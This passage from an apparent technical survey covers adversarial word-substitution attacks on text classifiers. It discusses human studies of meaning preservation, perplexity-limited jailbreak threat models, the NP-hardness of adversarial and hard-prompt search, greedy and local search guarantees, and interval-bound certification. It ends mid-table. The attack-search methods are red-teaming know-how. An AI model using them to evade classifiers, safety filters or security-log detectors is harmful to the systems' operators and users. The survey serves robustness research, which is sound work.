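Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label that a person would choose. Morris and colleagues tested the claim about meaning by taking 100 successful attacks from each combination of attack and dataset. They asked ten online workers to rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below the researchers' threshold of 4 ("agree"). They also warned against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words are the same.

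They then used human ratings to choose stricter limits: a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, plus a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to 3.94–4.18 on the three datasets that people rated. Across five datasets, attack success against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The limit on word embeddings had the greatest effect, and without it, success rose back to 53–87%.

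Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The attacks' low success rates may overstate this robustness, because the strict limits also block valid attacks. The evidence on grammar is even weaker, because the attack had already filtered the final texts with the same checker that found no new errors in them. That checker also detected an average of only 0.97 errors per text when Chiang and Lee deliberately broke an average of 4.37 verbs in each.

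Hauser and colleagues had people judge single swaps from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, they showed workers 100 swaps with a few words of context, and five workers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each swap preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

Most attacks change several words, so the researchers estimated how often every swap in a text would be acceptable. If a share q of all swaps is valid and p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, then

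P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ

With q = 0.24, a text with three swaps has a 1.4% chance of being valid. Hauser and colleagues averaged over the actual numbers of swaps and got about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for the worst attack, so they claimed that 96–99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

This formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, since readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each change is acceptable alone. But valid swaps may cluster in texts whose words have good synonyms, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, where 24% of texts contained only valid swaps and the rest contained none, 24% of attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%.

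The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), recruited 378 participants and tested nine attacks on film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant classified a mix of five altered texts and five unrelated originals as positive or negative. Participants chose the correct label for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected a computer of altering 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

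The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether participants chose the correct label. Changing more words made texts less clear and more suspicious. A cap on changed words may therefore help an attacker avoid notice, but there is no evidence in this study that it preserves the correct label.

Four attacks appear in both of the last two studies. The middle column below gives the share of swaps that Hauser and colleagues' workers rated above 5, and the last column gives the share of texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants labelled correctly.

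| Attack | Source of replacements | Acceptable swaps | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | BERT | 3% | 55.4% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the levels differ widely. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive, so many texts that keep their label will fail a test of meaning. Label accuracy on TextFooler's texts did not differ significantly from accuracy on the originals, yet participants rated how well those texts preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4.

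BAE comes last in both columns even though its sentence-similarity threshold, 0.936, is the strictest of the four. It uses BERT to propose words that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

### Comparisons under a flawed limit

An imperfect limit may still be good enough for comparing search methods, provided that everybody uses the same one. Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic algorithm this way. TextFooler had higher published success rates, but its limits were also looser. Under those limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of film reviews and the greedy search on 91.1%. Under the strict limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could be chance. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser limits, and the genetic algorithm needed over 40 times as many model queries for its small gain.

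A flawed limit makes models harder to compare, because a model can score well for a mistake. In one of TextFooler's attacks on a film review, "riveting" became "baffling". A classifier that ignored this substitution would count as robust, even though it had missed a change in meaning.

Hauser and colleagues trained models on swaps similar to those used in attacks, replacing important words in the training texts with random neighbours in embedding space. TextFooler's success rate then fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on news and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. If most attacks do change the meaning, part of this improvement may come from the model's predictions staying the same when the meaning changes.

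Word frequency also affects the comparison. In the news data, the words that TextFooler replaced had appeared a median of 736 times in training, while their replacements had appeared a median of 18 times. Kuleshov and colleagues argue that when the vocabulary is large and the dataset is limited, many words correlate with a label by chance. A model with more training data might therefore score better just because it has seen more of the rare words. A shared distance limit makes the test repeatable, but someone still has to check that the original labels fit the altered texts.

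### From preserved meaning to plausible text

Attacks on prompted models largely avoid this problem, because no original label has to stay correct. An attacker can leave a forbidden request unchanged and add a meaningless string. Attacks that rewrite the request instead still have to preserve what is being requested.

A different limit has since returned. Strings that come from a search over tokens often look like gibberish, and a defender can filter out implausible text. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

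exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) )

Text has lower perplexity when a language model predicts it better. A perplexity limit allows every string below some threshold, regardless of meaning. It can block legitimate inputs such as source code or unusual names, and it lets through fluent text written to deceive.

In 2025, Boreiko and colleagues proposed a threat model for jailbreaks, a statement of what the attacker may do, that limits perplexity as measured by an N-gram model. An N-gram model predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it, using counts from a large body of text. The limit does not depend on the chatbot under attack, so researchers can apply the same one to every chatbot. Checking it during a search also takes little compute. With N = 2, swapping one token affects only two terms in the perplexity calculation, those for that token and the next. Other attacks add a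 fluency penalty to the objective of a relaxed search.

### A local geometry from two encoders

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, try to recover something like a norm ball for meaning close to one text. They use two encoders. The proxy encoder measures how much the meaning has changed, and the target encoder feeds the classifier under attack. The attacker wants to move the target's vector as far as possible while moving the proxy's by at most a budget η.

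The researchers describe small changes to the text with a vector u of continuous coordinates, such as small shifts in the weights of a token blend. Let J_M and J_P be the matrices of derivatives of the target and proxy vectors with respect to u, and write A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_PᵀJ_P. For small u, the target moves by a squared distance of about uᵀAu and the proxy by about uᵀBu. The attacker's problem becomes

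maximise uᵀAu subject to uᵀBu ≤ η²

The allowed set is now an ellipsoid, which is a norm ball in stretched coordinates. It is convex, and a single number sets its size. The maximum is η²λ\*, where λ\* is the largest value of uᵀAu / uᵀBu. λ\* is also the largest λ that solves the generalised eigenvalue problem Au = λBu, which standard software can handle.

Suppose there are two directions of change, and A and B are diagonal matrices with entries 4 and 9 for A, and 4 and 1 for B. In the first direction both encoders move equally far, so the ratio is 1. In the second the ratio is 9, and the target moves three times as far as the proxy. The attacker chooses the second direction, so λ\* = 9.

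A high λ\* shows that the encoders disagree, but the proxy may be wrong. If the proxy's output did not change at all when a word was replaced with its antonym, the ratio in that direction could be infinite. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that the outputs of real encoders do change too little for antonyms. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to the diagonal of B, which keeps λ\* finite but does not show whether the meaning was preserved.

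The researchers tested the theory on FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, using 190 sentences and a Sentence-BERT model as the proxy. Most of the movement that λ\* measures did not affect the classifier's decision. In the test with token blends, λ\* exceeded the squared movement in the direction that affects the decision by a median factor of about 110. Bounds based on λ\* alone were therefore almost useless except at very small budgets.

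The first-order approximation also breaks down near one-hot vectors, which represent real text. The researchers represented each token as a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. They gave the original token a score of 20 and the other 30,521 tokens a score of 0, so the original's weight is p = 0.99994. The derivative of this weight with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), or about 0.00006, so the softmax is almost flat. The attacker has to make a large change in u to affect the encoders' outputs even slightly, and the first-order approximation no longer holds over that distance.

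The researchers lowered the score from 20 to 10 to find a range where the approximation worked. This left the original token with only 42% of the weight, so the blends were mostly other tokens. Even then, the predicted and actual movements agreed only up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the actual movement was smaller than predicted, because a blend cannot leave the convex hull of the token embeddings. In a separate test, no real paraphrase lay within a budget of about 0.25, roughly eight times the budget at which the approximation stopped working.

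For that test, the researchers generated up to 40 paraphrases per sentence and assumed that both encoders respond linearly to combinations of them. The linear model predicted that about 97% of sentences would be vulnerable at the largest budget, but a search over the actual paraphrases succeeded on only about 39%. Part of the gap exists because 40 paraphrases cover few of the possible directions.

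The theory did better at ranking sentences by vulnerability. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari scored each sentence by dividing its distance from the decision boundary by the movement available per unit of budget. When some paraphrase within the median budget could flip one sentence but none could flip another, the score ranked the two correctly about 91% of the time. However, they used the same paraphrases to compute the score and to determine the outcome, so the test was easier than predicting the effect of new paraphrases.

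## How hard exact search is, and when greedy search has a guarantee

A rule about meaning or fluency determines which texts an attacker may use, but the attacker still has to find the one with the highest J. Trying them all takes too long, though a clever method may be able to skip most of them. For example, a million names can be ordered in more than 10^5,000,000 ways, yet a laptop can sort them alphabetically in about a second. There are strong reasons to think that no such shortcut works for adversarial search in general, but in some special cases a simple greedy search is guaranteed to find a text whose J is fairly close to the highest possible.

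### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 5^n, the number of versions of an n-word text with five options per word.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check efficiently. "Does any allowed text reach a J of at least 0.9?" is in NP, because we can check a candidate text by running the model on it and computing J.

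A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Researchers have studied NP-complete problems since the early 1970s without finding an efficient method for any of them. Most believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

Researchers usually show that a new problem is NP-hard by reduction. They translate every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new problem with the same answer, so an efficient method for solving the new problem would also solve the old one efficiently.

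One successful text proves that a model is vulnerable, but when all the allowed texts fail, no known method always gives a comparably short proof of that.

### From subset sum to word swaps

Lei and colleagues consider a text of n positions with up to k options at each, the original word and at most k − 1 replacements. The adversary may change at most m positions and wants the highest score for a chosen wrong label. To show that this maximization is NP-hard, they start from subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to exactly a target W.

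The reduction turns each number into a word. The original word at position i has the embedding sᵢ, followed by zeros, and its replacements all have the embedding 0. Keeping a word therefore includes its number in the total, and replacing the word drops it. The classifier adds up the embeddings, and the adversary maximises

J = −(total − W)²

J can reach 0 only if some subset adds up to W. An efficient method for finding the best text would therefore solve subset sum.

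With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13, no subset adds up to the target 14. The closest total is 13, so J\* = −1. If the adversary can blend tokens, it can keep the original word in full at the position worth 13 and give it a weight of one third at the position worth 3. The total is then 14, so the relaxed maximum is 0 and the relaxation gap is 1. The problem is hard only because each word must be either kept or replaced. When blending is allowed and the numbers are positive, the adversary needs no search. It adds the numbers one by one and uses a fraction of the number that would overshoot the target.

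Lei and colleagues say that the problem is hard even for some convex classifiers, and in their appendix they maximise the squared distance from the target. But their argument depends on finding the closest match, so the objective has to be minus the squared distance, which is concave. Hardness is more striking for a concave objective, because concave functions are the easiest kind to maximise over a continuous region.

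The proof is limited as a description of real attacks because it lets the adversary change any number of words. If the adversary can change at most a fixed number m, exhaustive search takes polynomial time, roughly n^m, but it can still be slow. A 239-word review with five options per word, including the original, and at most four changes has about 3.4 × 10^10 versions. Checking them all at a thousand per second would take over a year.

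Subset sum is also easy when the numbers are small whole numbers, because a program can record every total reached so far and update the record as it considers each number. The hard cases need numbers whose digit count grows with how many numbers there are, but real models store each embedding entry in a fixed number of bits.

The reduction also depends on interactions between words. In the example, dropping the 3 helps or hurts depending on which other numbers remain. Lei and colleagues prove that maximising the straight-line estimate of J is easy, because the estimate leaves out these interactions.

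### At most one substitute per word

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, describe the same kind of search in terms of substitutes instead of positions. Let Bᵢ be the substitution set at position i, without the original word, and let V contain the substitutes for all positions, each tagged with its position. An altered text is then a subset S of V, and the adversary solves

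maximise J(S) subject to |S ∩ Bᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i

An attack on "I love this movie" might be able to replace "love" with "like" or "favor", and "movie" with "film" or "picture". Choosing the subset {like, film} gives "I like this film". The attack can choose at most one substitute for each word. This is a partition matroid constraint, which divides the items into groups and limits how many can be chosen from each. Maximising an arbitrary function under such a constraint is NP-hard.

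Greedy search behaves differently under the two descriptions. Lei and colleagues define f(S) as the highest score the adversary can reach by changing words at any of the positions in S. Adding a position never lowers f, because the adversary can leave the word there unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' version, adding a substitute forces a change in the text, so J can fall.

However, with 15 options at each of ten positions, computing a single exact value of f may require scoring 15^10 texts, or about 580 billion. Practical greedy attacks therefore choose a position and its replacement together, as in Liu and colleagues' version of the problem.

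### A transformer built from a logic puzzle

Subset sum gives a very simple classifier, but *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a hardness result for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The paper calls a prompt made of real tokens a hard prompt. The problem is to decide, given a transformer, a set of question-and-answer pairs and a loss α, whether placing some hard prompt before every question brings the model's average loss on the answers down to α or less.

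The problem limits the prompt's length to c·Lᵈ, where L is the length of the longest answer and c and d are constants. Without such a limit, the shortest successful prompt might be too long to check efficiently. With the limit, the problem is in NP, because a computer can efficiently check a proposed prompt by running the transformer on it and computing the loss.

Yu and colleagues show that the question is also NP-hard, by reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the solver must choose values that make every clause true. For any such puzzle, Yu and colleagues construct a vocabulary, a transformer, a task and a loss threshold such that a successful prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The size of the construction grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. 3-SAT contains no large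 numbers, so the shortcut for subset sum doesn't apply.

The question remains NP-complete with only one question-and-answer pair. The loss is then the token-forcing loss for one target continuation, so this case is very close to the search for a jailbreak. The result also holds if the model always outputs its most probable next token and the prompt must produce the answer exactly. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard as well, because comparing that prompt's loss with α would answer the yes-or-no question.

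### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Greedy search repeatedly makes the single change that raises J the most. It has a guarantee if the changes have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. A function f of sets is submodular if, for every set A inside a larger set B and every item x outside B,

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B)

For example, adding a hostile word to a review may greatly lower a classifier's score for the review if it contains no other hostile words, but hardly change the score if it already contains three.

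Suppose f is submodular, adding an item never lowers f, and the adversary may choose any m items. Let G be the gain of the best set over the unaltered text, and let g be the gain greedy search has made so far. Adding all m items of the best set now would bring the gain to at least G. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding these items separately sum to at least G − g. So at least one of them gains (G − g)/m or more, and the greedy choice gains at least as much.

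Each step thus closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps, the gap is at most

(1 − 1/m)^m · G ≤ G/e

where e is about 2.718. Greedy search therefore obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best gain. With m = 4, the bound is slightly better, at 68%.

An attack can achieve a large share of the best possible gain and still fail. Suppose a classifier changes its answer when a score rises above zero. If the score starts at −2 and the best text would raise it to 1, the best possible gain is 3. Greedy search is guaranteed to gain only about 1.9, which could leave the score at −0.1 and the answer unchanged.

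### Lei and colleagues' two theorems

Lei and colleagues state that f is submodular for two simplified kinds of text classifier.

One is a convolutional network, which slides a set of filters along the text and computes a number for each filter at every short window of words. The network keeps only each filter's highest value, then adds up these maxima with fixed weights. The theorem requires that the windows do not overlap, that the output weights are non-negative, and that the adversary considers only replacements that do not lower any filter's value. The theorem also omits dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and the final softmax, so it applies to a raw score rather than a probability.

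Taking a maximum has diminishing returns. A swap that raises a filter's output to 5 in one window adds 3 to the maximum if the previous maximum was 2, but adds nothing if another swap has already raised it to 6. A sum of such maxima with non-negative weights also has diminishing returns.

The other classifier is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, whose running state is one number:

hₜ = φ(w·hₜ₋₁ + m·vₜ₋₁ + b)

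Here v is the embedding of a word, m a vector of weights, w and b fixed numbers, and φ the activation function. The classifier's score is the final state times a number y. The theorem requires w and y to be positive and φ to be concave and non-decreasing. A concave function flattens as its input grows, so a swap adds less once other swaps have raised the state. Common activation functions aren't concave everywhere. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is convex, and sigmoid and tanh are concave only for inputs above zero.

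The convolutional theorem needs further conditions. Its proof treats each window as a unit that changes as a whole. If a window contains two words and the adversary can change them separately, f may not be submodular. Suppose a filter adds 1 for each of two swaps, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU:

| Swaps made | Sum inside the filter | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 0 |
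| Second only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier z₁z₂ example, each swap alone gains 0 and both together gain 1, so greedy search stalls. If a third swap gains 0.01 and the adversary may make two changes, greedy search takes the third swap and finishes with a gain of 0.01 instead of 1. Shrinking the third swap's gain brings the ratio of greedy search's gain to the best possible gain as close to zero as we like, so greedy search has no guarantee for functions of this kind.

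The theorem can also fail with one-word windows if a word has several replacements. Suppose the classifier has three filters that all start at 0, with output weights of 1, 1 and 1.5. Four replacements are available, and each raises the filters shown from 0 to 1:

| Replacement | Position | Filters raised | Gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 1 |
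| T | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the adversary may change only position 1, the best score is 2, using P. Adding position 3 raises it to 2.5, using Q and T, a gain of 0.5. But if position 2 is also available, adding position 3 raises the best score from 2.5 to 3.5, a gain of 1, so the returns increase. Lei and colleagues miss this case because their proof treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences.

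An attack that commits to a word at each step does worse on this example. It picks P first, after which R and T add nothing, so it finishes with a score of 2. The best text, with Q, R and T, scores 3.5, so greedy search reaches only 57% of the best score. This contradicts the 63% guarantee that Liu and colleagues quote for greedy search with at most one substitute per word. The classical guarantee under that constraint is one half, and the ratio in this example approaches one half as the third filter's weight rises towards 2.

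The theorems don't cover even the models in Lei and colleagues' own experiments, which were a convolutional network with three-word windows and a recurrent network (an LSTM) with 512 hidden units. A transformer is even further from meeting the theorems' conditions. It represents each token with hundreds or thousands of numbers, has both positive and negative weights, and has no separate windows, because its attention layers let each token affect the representations of later tokens or of all tokens.

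Attention also multiplies quantities that different swaps control. One swap can increase the weight on a position while another changes the information stored there, and neither may matter much without the other, as in the two-swap filter. The weights at each attention step sum to 1, so a swap that increases the weight on one token reduces the total weight on the others. A change that helps alone may therefore hurt in combination.

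### Measured violations, and weaker guarantees

Liu and colleagues found increasing returns in a BERT classifier trained on IMDB film reviews. They measured the probability that it assigned to the label "negative" as they inserted two substitutes into a sentence:

| Substitutes used | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| None | 2.432 × 10⁻⁵ |
| "get" | 2.724 × 10⁻⁵ |
| "cinema" | 2.664 × 10⁻⁵ |
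| Both | 3.141 × 10⁻⁵ |

On its own, "get" adds 2.92 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability, an increase of 12%. After "cinema", it adds 4.77 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of 18%. The returns therefore increase on a logarithmic scale as well as in absolute terms. When probabilities are this small, effects that add in the classifier's raw score multiply in the probability. This could produce increasing absolute returns by itself, but it doesn't explain the larger percentage increase.

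The researchers then tested 100 texts from each of three datasets, with a different classifier for each: a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. Only one of the 300 texts had a submodular objective. The test is strict, since one small violation among all the possible sets is enough to fail it. The 63% theorem can't be applied directly to the other 299 texts, but the result doesn't show how badly greedy search would do on them.

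To account for the size of the violations, Liu and colleagues use a submodularity index. It compares the total of several items' separate gains with their gain together, and takes the worst case:

index = min over A and S of [ Σ (gain from adding x to A, for each x in S) − (gain from adding all of S to A) ]

The index is never negative for a submodular function. The two-swap filter gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

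They also replace greedy search with local search. At each step, the search can add a substitute, restore an original word, or exchange one substitute for another, and it makes whichever change raises J the most. It stops when no single change raises J. They prove that the final text scores at least half of J\* if J is submodular and at least one word has more than two substitutes. If J isn't submodular, the bound gets worse by the index times a number that grows with the size of the search.

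That multiplier can make the guarantee very weak. Suppose there are 100 substitutes, and the text found and the best text each use five, with none in common. The multiplier is then 470, so an index of only −0.001 can lower the bound by 0.47, nearly half the range of J, which is a probability.

On one film-review sentence, Liu and colleagues scored every allowed text to find both J\* and the index. The guaranteed score was close to 0.5, enough to make a successful attack very likely, and local search nearly reached the optimum. But they could calculate the guarantee only after this exhaustive search, which had already solved the problem.

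Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, offer a different kind of guarantee, for inputs such as words, diagnosis codes and entries in security logs. Their method, FEAT, uses gradients to shortlist L positions and then treats these as slot machines with unknown payouts. It spends most of its tries on positions that have paid well and some on positions it has rarely tried. Regret is the total payout lost by not playing the best machine every time. Bao and colleagues bound the expected regret after T tries by

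Σ [ 8(δ²/Δ + 2) log T + αΔ/(α − 2) ]

The sum is over the L positions. Δ is how far a position's average reward falls below that of the best position, δ² is the variance of its reward, and α sets how much the method explores.

Since log T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per try falls towards zero in a long search. But regret is measured against the best single position on the shortlist, so the bound does not limit how far the final text falls short of J\*. The theory also assumes that the payouts stay the same, while in an attack each swap can change the value of the next. Bao and colleagues restart the search periodically to reduce this problem, but acknowledge they have no proof that this works.

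The bound also gives no useful guarantee at the lengths they used. They restarted the search after a number of tries equal to a third of the permitted changes, so after two tries when the limit was six. Each position then adds at least 16 log 2, or about 11, to the bound on regret. Payouts lie between 0 and 2, so the regret over two tries cannot exceed 4.

In experiments on Yelp reviews with at most six changed words, FEAT fooled the classifier on 97% of texts with an average of 887 model evaluations. An extensive greedy search also reached 97% but needed 24,000 evaluations. On security logs with at most five changes, FEAT reached 92% with 111 evaluations, while greedy search reached 80% with 37,000.

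### How the search methods compare

Lei and colleagues compared three ways to choose word substitutions, using the same substitution sets. The gradient method used only the straight-line estimate. Objective-guided greedy search ran the classifier on each possible single-word change and kept the best. Their own gradient-guided greedy search picked the five positions with the largest gradients and then tried combinations of replacements across all five.

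The table gives the success rates against the convolutional network when each method could change up to 20% of the words. The news task was to separate real news from fake.

| Dataset | Gradient only | Objective-guided greedy | Gradient-guided greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam filtering | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

On News, gradient-guided search also took only about a fifth as long as objective-guided search. That is surprising, because with 15 replacements at each of five positions, plus the option of keeping the original word, there would be about a million combinations per round. Presumably filtering left far fewer replacements, or the program did not try every combination.

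Trying several positions together can find swaps that work only in combination. But in the two-swap filter, the gradient is zero before either swap, so ranking positions by gradient would not put those two at the top of the list.

Another problem with the comparison is that Lei and colleagues left 5% dropout on during the attack, so the classifier's output varied randomly between runs. They point out that the effect of a single swap may be too small to distinguish from this noise, while five swaps together produce a larger change. Some of their method's advantage over objective-guided search may therefore come from coping better with noise. The News results fit this explanation. Raising the limit from 5% to 20% of the words increased objective-guided search's success only from 26.2% to 28.4%, as if the search had stopped making progress long before reaching the limit. On Yelp, the same increase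 raised it from 12.7% to 45.0%.

Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison without using gradients. They replaced the search method in five published attacks with local search, keeping each attack's substitution sets. Two of the original methods, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, keep a population of altered texts. The genetic algorithm combines and mutates the most successful texts, while particle swarm optimisation moves each text towards the best versions found so far. The other three methods are greedy and never revisit a word once they have decided on it.

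In each row below, both searches use the same substitution sets. A query is one run of the model under attack. MR and SST-2 contain single sentences from film reviews.

| Original search | Data and model | Original success, queries | Local search success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | SST-2, BERT | 89.4%, 1,642 | 89.6%, 344 |
| Particle swarm | IMDB, BERT | 94.8%, 5,375 | 94.2%, 4,332 |
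| Genetic algorithm | IMDB, LSTM | 94.6%, 2,257 | 99.3%, 665 |
| Greedy (TextFooler) | MR, BERT | 78.6%, 128 | 92.9%, 614 |
| Greedy (PWWS) | IMDB, convolutional | 82.8%, 153 | 85.6%, 599 |

Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of 26 combinations of attack, dataset and model. It usually needed far fewer queries than the population methods but several times as many as the greedy methods based on word importance. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that could only add substitutes, which makes it ordinary greedy search. Its success rate was consistently lower, which shows that being able to undo an earlier choice helps.

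The differences in success rate are still fairly small for an NP-hard problem. Particle swarm and local search fooled BERT on nearly the same share of texts, although neither is guaranteed to find the optimum. But every search stopped at its first success, so these results do not show how close any method came to J\*.

### Why trained models can still be easy to attack

NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all possible models. Both reductions use a model built from the puzzle, so that finding the best text means solving the puzzle. Trained models are not built this way, and neither proof shows that their search problems resemble hard puzzles. Even 3-SAT is often easy in practice, and standard programs solve many industrial examples with very large numbers of variables.

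The theorems also don't apply to a single chatbot with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, because it has a finite number of possible inputs. Complexity theory describes how difficulty grows across an unlimited family of problems. Searching one chatbot's inputs may still take longer than the age of the universe, but NP-hardness doesn't imply that it must.

Most attackers also don't need the best text. Against a classifier, they need only a text that changes the label, and there may be many of those. HydraText, introduced in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), can work without gradients or probabilities, using only the model's output label. Until a label changes, it cannot rank texts with the same number of substitutions by how close they are to success, so it keeps trying random substitutions. It still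 fooled BERT on 93.9% of MR sentences and 96.3% of news texts, after an average of 955 and 3,804 queries. Some of these texts will have changed their meaning, but the search had little trouble finding texts that changed the label.

Hardness is a bigger obstacle for a defender who wants to prove robustness, because the defender has to rule out every text in X. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can do this exactly for every model, so practical proofs rely on upper bounds, such as those from a relaxation.

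## Convex hulls of substitution sets, from 2019

In 2019, two groups of researchers worked out upper bounds of this kind for text classifiers. They tried to prove that no allowed text fools the classifier, rather than search for one that does. Let J be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label. If an upper bound on J over all allowed texts is below zero, the classifier labels every one of them correctly. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

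### Hulls and boxes

A word and its substitutes are a few points in embedding space, and their convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points. The relaxed set R contains every sequence formed by picking one point from the hull at each position in a text. R includes all the allowed texts, but a list of the substitutes at each position is enough to describe it.

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) argues that the hull is the ideal region, because no smaller convex set contains every substitute. Any extra space would add perturbations that make it harder for a model to learn useful information. But hulls are difficult to propagate through a network, so the simplest methods replace them with boxes. For each coordinate of the embedding, the box runs from the lowest value in the substitution set to the highest.

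Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hull is a triangle and the box is a square with twice the area. The square includes the corner (1, 1), which is not a blend of the three words. The mismatch is much worse in realistic spaces. With eight substitutes and 300 coordinates, the hull has at most eight dimensions, while the box usually has some width in all 300.

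### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes a box through the network one layer at a time, keeping a lowest and a highest possible value for every number the network computes. Researchers had already used it on image classifiers. In 2019, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues) applied it to text.

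Consider one output of a linear layer, y = a · x + b, where each input xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The output is highest when every positive weight multiplies its highest input and every negative weight multiplies its lowest. In terms of midpoints and half-widths,

μ = a · (l + u)/2 + b

r = |a| · (u − l)/2

and y lies between μ − r and μ + r. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

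For the square above, take a = (1, 1) and b = −1. Then μ = 0 and r = 1, so y lies between −1 and 1, and the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The three actual words give y = −1, 0 and 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 for all of them. The upper bound of 1 is reached only at the corner (1, 1), which is not one of the words.

Each layer's output intervals become the next layer's input intervals, up to the final scores. The bound on J is the highest possible score of a wrong label minus the lowest possible score of the correct one.

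Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and softmax, two operations common in text models. The extreme values of a product always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so IBP computes four products and keeps the smallest and largest. A softmax weight is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible.

Each rule is correct for independent inputs. But the inputs to a layer inside a network all depend on the same words, and IBP discards this dependence after every step.

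### The three-token example with a hull

The embeddings in the three-token example were 0, 1 and 4, so the hull and the box are both the interval from 0 to 4. J(z) = z(4 − z) peaks at z = 2, where it equals 4. The best token, B, gives 3, so the relaxation gap is 1.

IBP gives a much higher bound of 16, because it bounds z and 4 − z separately, each between 0 and 4, and then multiplies the two upper limits. To reach 16, z would have to be 4 in the first factor and 0 in the second. The IBP bound exceeds J\* by 13, of which 1 comes from the hull and 12 from the interval arithmetic.

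The second part depends on how we write the formula. J(z) also equals 4 − (z − 2)². In this form, z − 2 lies between −2 and 2, so its square lies between 0 and 4, and IBP gives the exact maximum over the hull, which is 4.

A convex J has no hull gap at all. Its value at a blend is never higher than the same blend of its values at the tokens:

J(Σ w_v e_v) ≤ Σ w_v J(e_v) ≤ max J(e_v)

So no blend does better than the best single token. The same holds for several positions, because every point in R is a weighted average of allowed texts.

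The best text can still be very hard to find. Take a set of points with lines joining some of them, and give each point one position in a text, where the token's embedding is either 0 or 1. Let

J = Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

with one term for each line. This J is convex, and on real tokens it counts the lines whose two ends have different tokens. Maximising it is the max-cut problem, a classic NP-hard problem. The maximum lies at a corner, but n positions have 2ⁿ corners.

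The three-token J has the opposite problem. It is concave, so gradient ascent easily finds its maximum over the hull, but that maximum lies between two tokens. A trained network is generally neither convex nor concave, and it can have both problems at once.

### Certified film reviews

Jia and colleagues let the adversary replace every word in a text at once, with up to eight options per word from a counter-fitted embedding space. The median IMDB review had 10^31 versions and the largest had 10^271.

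A model's robust accuracy is the share of test reviews for which it classifies every version correctly. This could not be computed directly, but two measurements bound it. Accuracy against a genetic attack is an upper bound, since the attack may miss a version that the model misclassifies. The share of reviews that IBP certifies is a lower bound.

| Model and training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
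|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
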